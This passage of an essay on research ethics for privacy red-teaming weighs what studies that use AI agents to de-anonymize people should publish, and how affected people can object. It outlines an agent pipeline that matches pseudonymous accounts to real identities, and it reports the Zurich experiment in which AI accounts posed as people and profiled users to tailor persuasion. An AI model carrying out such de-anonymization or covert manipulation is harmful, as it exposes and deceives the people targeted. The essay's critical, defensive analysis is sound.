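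Lermen and colleagues withheld their web-search agent, its prompts and settings, the code for matching accounts, and the processed profiles. The profiles came from public pages, but the team argued that real people's profiles "should not be made available as research artifacts". The distinction is sensible because people can edit or delete a public profile but not a copy in a research dataset.

They released no code, following earlier re-identification studies, which often withheld theirs because defenses typically don't exist once the data is out. In ordinary security work, researchers can release attack code after users have installed the fix, but here there is no fix to wait for, so there is no obvious date when the code becomes safe to release.

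### Is the added risk really small?

Both papers are open to the objection that withholding the prompts achieves little if publication adds little risk, and that if withholding them does protect people, publishing the rest must put those people in some danger. In a blog post about the study, Lermen and colleagues accept that publishing carries some danger, acknowledging that their results and "approximate methods" could speed up misuse.

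The two positions are compatible if the added risk depends on who is reading. A fraud gang with a good programmer could build the attack without the paper. An angry colleague probably couldn't, or wouldn't bother, but might paste a ready-made prompt into a chatbot, and withholding the prompts prevents that. The gang would learn little from the published finding. Pseudonymous users would learn more, since they probably knew the least about the risk, and they had the most to lose.

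Later studies of the same interviews partly test Li's view that capable people could identify the scientists without her prompts. Lermen and colleagues identified more scientists than Li had without using them, which supports her view. But her paper also drew attention to a dataset that was still online, and several teams then tried to identify the people in it. Those teams published no names. Attackers who also tried to identify people would have no reason to report it, so nobody knows whether any did.

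Li practically had to name the dataset, because her warning was about that release. A team with a more general message can describe the kind of data it used without saying where to find it.

The argument that publishing adds little risk is weakest for attacks on many people at once. According to Lermen and colleagues, the ability to identify one person "comes for free" with a leading AI agent. To match thousands of accounts, they built a four-stage system, which the paper explains in some detail, including how much individual stages contribute. For example, adding a reasoning stage raised the share of LinkedIn users matched to their Hacker News accounts from 4.4% to 45.1%, with 99% of matches correct in both cases. An appendix includes the prompts used to filter, summarize and compare Reddit histories.

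The team withheld the prompts that a reader could most easily replace and printed some that would help with matching at scale. One could defend this choice because the Reddit tests produced no names and readers need the prompts to judge the results. But the paper's statements on ethics and open science don't explain why only the withheld prompts were too dangerous to print.

The team's best argument for publishing is that they wanted to document the threat while the attack still takes some skill, so that people could respond before anyone can carry it out. The blog post recommends that platforms limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying, and that users think about how their city, job and hobbies combine to identify them. This advice helps with future posts but does much less for old ones, because people have already downloaded archives of them, including the Reddit archives the team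 used.

Some findings should stay private. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* for its 2026 security conference reminds authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish completed research. Suppose a team finds it can identify most members of one small support forum. The forum's owner can act on a private report, but few other people could do anything useful with a paper. If the finding applies more widely, the team can demonstrate it on less vulnerable people.

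### When a conference demands the code

Withholding material can prevent a team from publishing its paper. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper faces immediate rejection if its authors don't make their data and code permanently available to the public, even if the conference has already conditionally accepted it.

The rule has exceptions. For 2026, USENIX listed three acceptable reasons for withholding material: licensing restrictions, harm to study subjects, and the danger that someone will misuse an attack "before defenses are deployed". Authors had to explain their reasons when they submitted the paper, and reviewers decided whether those reasons were acceptable. If the reviewers rejected them, the authors had to share the material or the paper would not be published.

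These exceptions fit privacy attacks awkwardly. A defense against re-identification may never arrive, so an exception that applies only until one exists could be permanent. Affected people may not count as study subjects either, particularly if an ethics board has ruled that the study has no subjects. USENIX's wording for 2027 is better because it accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding material and doesn't mention a future defense. However, USENIX still requires an open-science appendix but has made the ethics appendix optional. A team that withholds its extraction code must therefore explain why in writing, but it doesn't have to volunteer its reasons for exposing people's addresses.

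Other conferences are less strict. For 2027, IEEE S&P, another of the four leading security conferences, only "strongly encouraged" researchers with accepted papers to share their materials.

An exception for sensitive material applies only to that material. In its call for artifacts (data, code and similar materials), USENIX expected authors to release the non-sensitive parts publicly, and it could withdraw acceptance from a paper whose authors restricted access to them. By that standard, Lermen and colleagues withheld too much. They could have released their scoring scripts, the code for the older algorithm they used as a comparison, and a list of confidence scores marked right or wrong, without the profiles. Readers could then have recalculated the main results without learning anything about the people profiled.

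### Substitutes for the real data

Synthetic datasets let readers run a team's analysis on invented people. This shows that the software works, but it can't confirm a claim that an attack succeeds against two-thirds of real users. Lermen and colleagues printed one invented profile summary to show what their system produces, and it serves readers as well as a real one would. Invented people must not be based on real ones, even in part. Synthetic data also doesn't make attack code any safer to release.

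**Access on request** suits masked records that may still contain clues to people's identities. USENIX recommends repositories such as Zenodo, which can store a file permanently and let researchers apply for access. Somebody has to judge those applications for years, perhaps after the doctoral student who ran the study has left. An applicant can also lie about the purpose, and the team has little control over the file once someone downloads it.

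A team can't promise to store a file permanently and also to delete it by the date that a privacy protocol should set. The team should deposit only masked records, delete the unmasked ones on schedule and explain the omission to the conference.

**Independent checking** keeps the data private but gives readers a reason to trust the results. At USENIX, at least two members of an evaluation committee examine each set of materials. They must treat the materials as confidential and may not keep any part of them. Authors can ask the committee to reproduce the results even if the materials will never be public.

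Sending a file of home addresses to two outside checkers would add to the exposure. A checker could instead rerun the analysis on the team's own computer and view a random sample of matches without taking copies. For the nine scientists in the Anthropic interviews, an outside checker could have judged whether the evidence supported each name, but could not have confirmed that the name was correct.

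If a team withholds everything and nobody checks its work, readers can't tell careful research from exaggeration, and the team can use ethics as an excuse for weak evidence.

### What companies publish about privacy tests

AI companies also have to decide what to publish when they release a model with a system card or model card, a document that describes its safety tests. Few of the many numbers in these cards concern the people whose information is in the training data.

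OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives scores for eight categories of disallowed content, including extremism, self-harm and gore but not personal data. Its table of contents lists no section on privacy or memorization. OpenAI based these tests on difficult examples from real use of its products. It also replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model, using only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, has the same eight categories.

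OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5, released in 2025, included a personal-data score from its standard tests. OpenAI later moved to harder tests because models were scoring close to the maximum on the standard ones, which may be why the score disappeared. The score measured whether the model's answers complied with OpenAI's policy, not how much the model had memorized.

OpenAI also filters its training data to reduce personal information. It states this in both GPT-5.6 documents and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), but the passages on training data don't estimate how much personal information remains after filtering.

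OpenAI discloses more about how it treats the users whose conversations it uses in testing. For its GPT-Live voice models, it used recordings from people who had chosen to share them, checked whether those people had since opted out, and took steps to remove personal details. These are good precautions for users, but they don't protect people like Peter W., who may never have used ChatGPT.

Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes an updated set of tests on "tracking and surveillance". Judging by the name, they measure whether the model will help a user find or follow somebody. That is relevant to re-identification, but a model could refuse every such request and still produce a memorized phone number while answering a different question.

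Google's reporting is the hardest to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, dated September 2, 2026 on the company's *Model cards* page, refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for its approach to safety evaluation. Google DeepMind's older *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports five automated measures, such as text safety and unjustified refusals, each as a change from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The brief descriptions don't explain whose data the tests used or whether a leaked address would count against the text-safety score.

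A useful privacy entry would need only a few lines to give the number of extraction attempts, how many produced a real person's details, what kinds of details came out, and whether the product's usual filters were on. It would not need to include any prompts. Some companies may already have these figures in the test records that European regulators expect.

OpenAI could also use its replay method to estimate how often ordinary conversations reveal a private person's address, provided it could tell real addresses from invented ones. The company has already used the method to estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy.

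### How masking fails

Researchers mask personal details in real examples more often than they invent examples. They might remove the name and phone number from a passage and publish the rest. If the rest is still on the web, a reader can search for one distinctive sentence and find the original page, with the name on it. Extraction studies are especially vulnerable because their examples are word-for-word copies of existing text. A reader may also be able to recover the masked details by prompting the same model with the published text.

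Private text may be traceable by searching for its wording. Li cites work by Brigham and colleagues that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles containing the machine-generated text. Quoting from one of those logs, even without naming the user, could have led readers to the article.

Paraphrasing defeats a search for exact words, but an AI agent can search by meaning. Li easily recovered some details that Anthropic had redacted, and her matches relied partly on descriptions that resembled a publication in substance rather than wording. In several interviews, the answers identified the person only in combination. Two masked quotations from one person are therefore riskier than two from different people.

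Lermen and colleagues in effect measured how poorly simple masking works. Their rule for the Hacker News profiles allowed details such as the name of a local café, because searching for the café wouldn't identify its customers. That is reasonable for any single detail, but the agent still identified two-thirds of the users. The team kept those clues because the experiment depended on them, but anyone who uses the same rule to mask a paper's examples will leave similar clues in unintentionally.

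Changing identifying details is safer than redacting them. Lermen and colleagues changed details in the figure illustrating their attack on an interview, and said so in the caption. An altered profile could match another real person, so it needs checking too. Before submission, someone outside the project should use a search engine and an AI agent to try to trace every example to a real person. This adds little exposure, because the team is about to publish the same words. If they succeed with any example, the team should replace it with an invented one.

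### A release checklist for reviewers

The questions below work for most studies of this kind. The other two columns apply them to Lermen and colleagues' paper.

| Question | What the team did | What a reviewer should request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone act on the finding? | Published it, with advice for users, platforms and AI companies | Nothing more |
| Could any of the numbers point to a person? | Reported totals for groups of at least 25 people | Nothing more |
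| Can a reader trace the examples? | Altered the details of one interview and invented one profile summary | An attempt by an outsider to trace the interview |
| Would the prompts help an unskilled attacker? | Withheld the web agent's prompts but printed those for Reddit histories | A reason for the difference, or removal of the printed ones |
| Can readers check the results without the attack code? | Withheld all the code | The scoring scripts and the comparison algorithm |
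| Who can see the names and profiles? | Withheld them from everyone outside the team | A date for deleting them |
| Can the team release any outputs safely? | Withheld the processed data | Confidence scores marked right or wrong, without profiles |
| Has anyone outside the team checked the matches? | Judged the nine interview matches itself | A confidential check by someone independent |

A reviewer should accept this paper and ask for the changes. The confidential check is the most important change, because the team's own report is the only evidence readers have for the nine interview matches.

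## Who can object, and what an objection can achieve

Even if a team takes every precaution described so far, someone may still object that it should never have run the study. How much the objection can achieve depends on that person's moral and legal standing. People have moral standing if a study affects them enough that reviewers ought to weigh their interests, and legal standing if a court or regulator has to hear them and could order a remedy.

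A person or company can have a moral claim without legal standing to sue, or the reverse. A nurse identified by a model from her gardening posts has a strong moral claim, but a US federal court would probably dismiss her suit if the team keeps her name in a locked file. A chatbot's developer can sue over a breach of its terms of service even when the breach cost it almost nothing.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

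The best-documented recent objection concerned a study of persuasion, not red-teaming. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran AI-generated accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They told neither the users nor the volunteer moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released.

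The moderators' public statement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), lists some of the people the accounts pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their past posts so the account could tailor its argument. The released comments aren't labeled by method, so users who received a reply can't tell whether the researchers profiled them.

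A researcher then employed by the university presented the planned study to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

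That advice wasn't binding. The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and told no one until they had finished. The moderators say the researchers also switched from arguments based on users' values, which the committee had authorized, to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

When the researchers disclosed the study in March 2025, the moderators complained to the university. They asked it to advise against publication and do what it could to prevent it, review how the study was approved, apologize publicly, and oversee AI experiments on people more strictly. They also asked it to require researchers to get moderators' permission before any study that involves interacting with users.

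The committee's chair replied that the matter had been carefully investigated, that the principal investigator had been formally warned, and that the committee would coordinate with communities before future experiments. The committee had no power to stop publication. The university also thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the study had produced important insights at minimal risk.

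On April 26 the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025) in the Washington Post. Within days Reddit had banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", and the researchers had decided not to publish. They later apologized. The private complaint had led to a warning and a promise, but the researchers gave up publication only after the moderators went public. Nobody outside the team can say whether the users' anger or Reddit's legal demands mattered more to that decision.

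Even then, the material remained available online. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) linked to its own copy of the draft results after public access to the original ended, and Jaidka and Ahmed put their dataset of comments online. They treated their analysis as exempt from ethics review because machines wrote the comments, and they said the comments contained no personally identifiable information. But some comments quote the users they reply to, which may make those users traceable.

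It was also hard to establish who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. Zurich's data-protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry, nor Reddit the outcome of its demands.

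Red-teamers who only query a model deceive nobody, so the most serious complaint against the Zurich team doesn't apply to them. The moderators made a similar distinction, telling Retraction Watch that they are happy to give researchers data and help, especially when researchers ask first, but that manipulating members is unacceptable. The complaint about profiling does apply, because a red-team study of inference consists entirely of inferring personal traits, which the Zurich team did as a step toward something else.

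### Whose interests reviewers should weigh

The person whose details are exposed has the strongest claim, since nobody else risks as much. But reviewers can't give every such person a veto, because one objection out of 200 could stop a study that protects everyone else in the training data, and a businessman with a fraud conviction could block research because a model repeats the court record. An affected person can reasonably demand changes that barely affect the study, such as deleting her record or leaving her out of the paper.

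Other people mentioned in her text are easier to overlook, because the team never looked for them. Li noticed that some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews had implied criticism of colleagues, who are easy to find once somebody identifies the interviewee. Medical researchers face a similar problem in challenge studies, where they deliberately infect healthy volunteers. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the accepted standards for that work, which include measures to stop the infection from spreading beyond the volunteers. The colleagues' claim is weaker because their interests may conflict with the interviewee's. A colleague may want the criticism removed, but the interviewee was entitled to make it. Reviewers should count the colleague's exposure as a harm, but not the criticism itself.

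Communities can suffer harms that no single member could claim. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A support forum could similarly lose its members after a study that names a few of them. Moderators are the obvious people to speak for a forum, but they are volunteers whom the members usually didn't elect. They may also refuse every request. The r/changemyview moderators wrote that they would have declined the Zurich study if asked. Extraction studies don't even have moderators to consult, because the people in a chatbot's training data don't form a community.

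A platform can enforce its rules, close accounts and pay lawyers, which its users mostly can't. Reddit's response was much faster than the university's. However, Reddit has an agreement that lets OpenAI train models on its users' posts, so its objection to other people's use of those posts is partly commercial. Its interests happened to match its users' in the Zurich case, but they might conflict if a red team found that a model trained on licensed Reddit posts reveals who wrote them.

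Reviewers should examine the developer's objection most carefully. A developer may know that a fix is a week away, that an example is easier to trace than the team thinks, or that the same attack works on a more sensitive product. It also has an interest in avoiding bad publicity, and may cite privacy because that sounds better than embarrassment. Reviewers can ask the developer what change would satisfy it. If masking an example or waiting two weeks would be enough, the objection is probably about protecting people. If only dropping the finding would satisfy the developer, reviewers should give the objection little weight unless the developer can explain why the finding itself is dangerous.

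Critics of one study can also make the opposite mistake of condemning a whole kind of research. In its response to the Zurich affair, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research objected to the secrecy but defended ethically conducted experiments in the public interest.

Regulators and advocacy groups can act for people who don't know they need help. Regulators can demand records and don't have to wait for a victim to come forward. But they choose cases according to their own priorities and powers, as the uncertainty in Zurich shows. Advocacy groups also have campaigns to run. When EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on the GDPR in October 2026, *AI* (2026), by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, called it "digital expropriation" and said member states had "passed" it, although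 the law had not changed.

### What the GDPR lets people demand

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to the use of their data when the controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task. They have to give reasons connected with their own situation, such as having a violent former partner. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh theirs, or needs the data for a legal claim.

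Researchers have more room to refuse objections, because people can't object to research that is necessary for a task in the public interest. According to PANELFIT's *Right to Object*, guidance from an EU-funded project, the controller has to prove the necessity but doesn't also have to show compelling grounds. The UK regulator applies a law with the same wording, and its guidance, ICO's *Right to object*, calls the right "more restricted" for research. A German public university could therefore refuse some objections that a Berlin start-up relying on legitimate interest would probably have to accept.

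A successful objection gives the person a right to have the data erased. Another exception applies here if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A team that has extracted 200 people's details would struggle to rely on this exception, because removing one record barely changes the leak rate, and the team can delete the person's address while still counting the leak.

Anyone who thinks an organization has misused their data can complain to a regulator free of charge, without proving harm. To get compensation, they must show that they were harmed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR isn't enough by itself, but that distress can count as harm and doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

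These rights work much better against a tester, who can delete a line from a file in seconds, than against a developer. Once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, the right to object is "largely theoretical", according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The woman's complaint may therefore erase the evidence that a model gives out her address without stopping the model from doing so. Before deleting her record, the team should offer to pass her complaint to the developer.

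### What a US federal court requires

The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff has to show a concrete harm. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a case whose facts closely resemble a re-identification test that matches the wrong people. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers and marked the credit files of those whose names matched. Most of them merely shared a name with somebody on the list.

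The lawsuit covered 8,185 people, but TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses, according to a summary in *Supreme Court Cases*. The court ruled five to four that those 1,853 could sue over the false alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's own files.

Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the harm must have a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognized, such as physical injury, lost money or damage to reputation. Congress can't meet this requirement just by passing a law that calls something an injury. The risk of future harm doesn't by itself support a claim for damages, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*. The four dissenting justices objected that the majority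 had taken away a remedy Congress had expressly given consumers.

A person whose details never leave a research team's encrypted file resembles the 6,332, but she would resemble the 1,853 if the team published her name beside a false accusation. The court also listed disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion as traditional harms, so someone whose private messages an agent has read might have a case even if the team published nothing, though Peter W. almost certainly wouldn't.

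Under the ruling, a serious and imminent risk of harm can still support a request for a court order to prevent that harm, but not a claim for damages. State courts follow their own rules on standing, and some of these are less strict. Proof is often the main difficulty in practice. For example, a woman who suspects that a chatbot gave a stalker her address would need the developer's logs to show it.

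### Complaints to boards, conferences and journals

Complaining to an institution is free and doesn't require legal standing. A US ethics board can suspend or end its approval of a study that breaks the board's requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. But if the board has ruled that the study involves no human subjects, it has no approval to withdraw. The complaint then has to go to the university's research-integrity office, which mostly looks for fraud and plagiarism. A research team can make objecting easier by listing a contact for objections in its paper and in any public notice, preferably someone who didn't work on the study.

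Complaining to a conference before publication is difficult because outsiders rarely know what authors have submitted. The Linux maintainers were well organized and could publicly ban a university. People whose phone numbers a model revealed have no such means of pressure.

Complaints can also work after publication. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how researchers retracted their study of Reddit posts after "extensive complaints", discussions with other researchers and feedback from people with lived experience. Their paper had stated that the study had ethical approval, but this did not prevent the complaints or the retraction. The retraction was voluntary, and other researchers might have refused. Retraction is also a poor remedy for exposure, because it leaves existing copies in place and may attract new readers to them.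 Someone who recognizes herself in an example should ask the journal to replace the example before asking for a retraction.

### Two cases against data holders

In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from more than 480,000 customers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Two researchers at the University of Texas then showed how to identify some of those customers using public film reviews. Netflix nevertheless announced a second contest in August 2009, with demographic details added to the data.

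Four customers sued in December 2009. MediaPost reported that one of them, suing as Jane Doe, said she was a closeted lesbian who would suffer if people worked out which films she had rented. The four wanted damages for the first release and a court order against further releases.

Netflix canceled the second contest on March 12, 2010. Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) reported that the lawsuit had triggered the cancellation. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, had contacted Netflix two months before anyone sued. In the FTC's closing letter, Mithal (2010) traces the staff's concern to the Texas research. In Netflix's announcement, *Netflix Prize Update*, Hunt (2010) mentions productive discussions with both the FTC and the plaintiffs' lawyers. It seems fairest to credit both the FTC and the lawsuit, as Princeton CITP's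 *Netflix Cancels the Netflix Prize 2* did at the time.

Netflix settled the lawsuit, so no court decided whether the first release was illegal. The FTC also closed its inquiry without deciding. Netflix promised that any later dataset would go only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use. Nobody could take back the first dataset, and Ko and colleagues were still using it in 2026. Jane Doe would probably have a harder time in court today, since much of her claim concerned what might happen if someone identified her. She could argue that releasing the records was itself a disclosure of private information, but Netflix would reply that the records contained no names.

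The South Korean case lasted much longer. Scatter Lab trained a chatbot called Iruda on private messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, which people had supplied to two of the company's other apps. In January 2021, soon after the launch, users reported that Iruda was producing what looked like real names and addresses. Choi reported in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation* that four civic groups called for an investigation on January 13. Two days later, Scatter Lab said it would destroy the database and the trained model once the official investigations were over, according to Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

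In April 2021 the privacy regulator found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The affected users did not win in court until June 12, 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court held that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent, and rejected its arguments that it had pseudonymized the data well enough and that the training was "scientific research". The rejection of the research argument is relevant to any company that plans to call its own privacy tests research, although the court was applying Korean law to a commercial product.

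The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won each, or roughly $73 to $290. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025), and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal.

Scatter Lab had used messages from about 600,000 people. Only about 300, or one in 2,000, joined the lawsuit at the start, according to Kang in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. By then the case had been in the national news for weeks, and people could at least remember whether they had used the apps. The 600,000 figure doesn't include the people at the other end of those conversations, who may never have heard of either app.

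### Speaking for people who don't know

Most people in an extraction study are less likely than the Iruda users to learn that their data is involved, because they have no app to remember using. People who never hear of a study can't object to it, so a team can't treat their silence as acceptance. Somebody has to raise the likely objections before the study starts, and there are three main ways to arrange that.

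**Advance consultation** means asking the people a study may affect, or others like them, what they think of the plan. Sen and colleagues recommend matching the amount of public engagement to a study's risks. The GDPR already requires an organization writing an impact assessment to seek the views of affected people or their representatives "where appropriate". The Zurich researchers argued that telling users would have made their experiment impossible. Most red teams can't make that argument, because a model's output doesn't change when a forum's members learn about the test.

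Consultation works well for a study of one forum, or of interviewees whom a data holder can still reach. It is harder when nobody knows whose details the study will extract. Emergency medicine researchers in the United States have a similar problem, because they can't know in advance who will have a cardiac arrest. They may test some emergency treatments on unconscious patients without consent, but they must first consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, and publicize the trial before and after. The comparison isn't perfect, since the patient may benefit from the treatment, while a person whose address is extracted gets nothing directly. For an extraction study, the team could consult an organization for abuse victims and a few people whose details have leaked before.

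The team should decide before consulting a group what it will do if the group says no. If the team plans to go ahead regardless, it shouldn't call the exercise consultation. A refusal from a support forum's moderators should normally end a study of that forum, because the team can use another dataset, but one organization's refusal shouldn't automatically end a study of a chatbot that millions of people use.

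**Lay members** sit on the review panel. US ethics boards must include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and one who has no other connection with the institution. An outsider may ask why the team needs real addresses when specialists no longer think to. But a lay member is often outnumbered, may know nothing about memorization, and never sees a study that the board's staff have classified as outside its authority. She also represents the public in general, so she may not speak for people who are hiding from someone. Lay members would add more to company review groups and conference ethics committees, which have no comparable requirement.

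**An appointed representative's** only job is to argue for the absent people. US rules require something similar for research on prisoners, where the review board must include a prisoner or a suitable prisoners' representative. In a red-team study, the representative could challenge the number of exposures in the protocol, decide whether testing resumes after the team hits a limit, and check that the right people get warnings. She would see masked results unless she needed a name. The main dangers are that she costs money, may guess wrongly about what people want, and may be picked for being agreeable if the team chooses and pays her. The ethics board should appoint her, or a partner university should if the team has no board.

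She would also need somewhere to take an objection that the team ignores. In some EU countries, a qualified nonprofit group can complain to a regulator or go to court without instructions from any affected person. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that such a group doesn't have to identify the individuals concerned. This rule suits extraction studies, because naming the victims would expose them again. The US has no general equivalent for privacy claims, so an American representative would depend mainly on any power to stop the study that the board gave her at the start.

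None of this is worth the trouble for a small study that uses planted markers or invented people. A study that expects to extract dozens of private individuals' details should have a representative, and if it draws on a community, it should consult that community too. Lay members are useful on any panel, but on their own they are too weak a safeguard for such a study.
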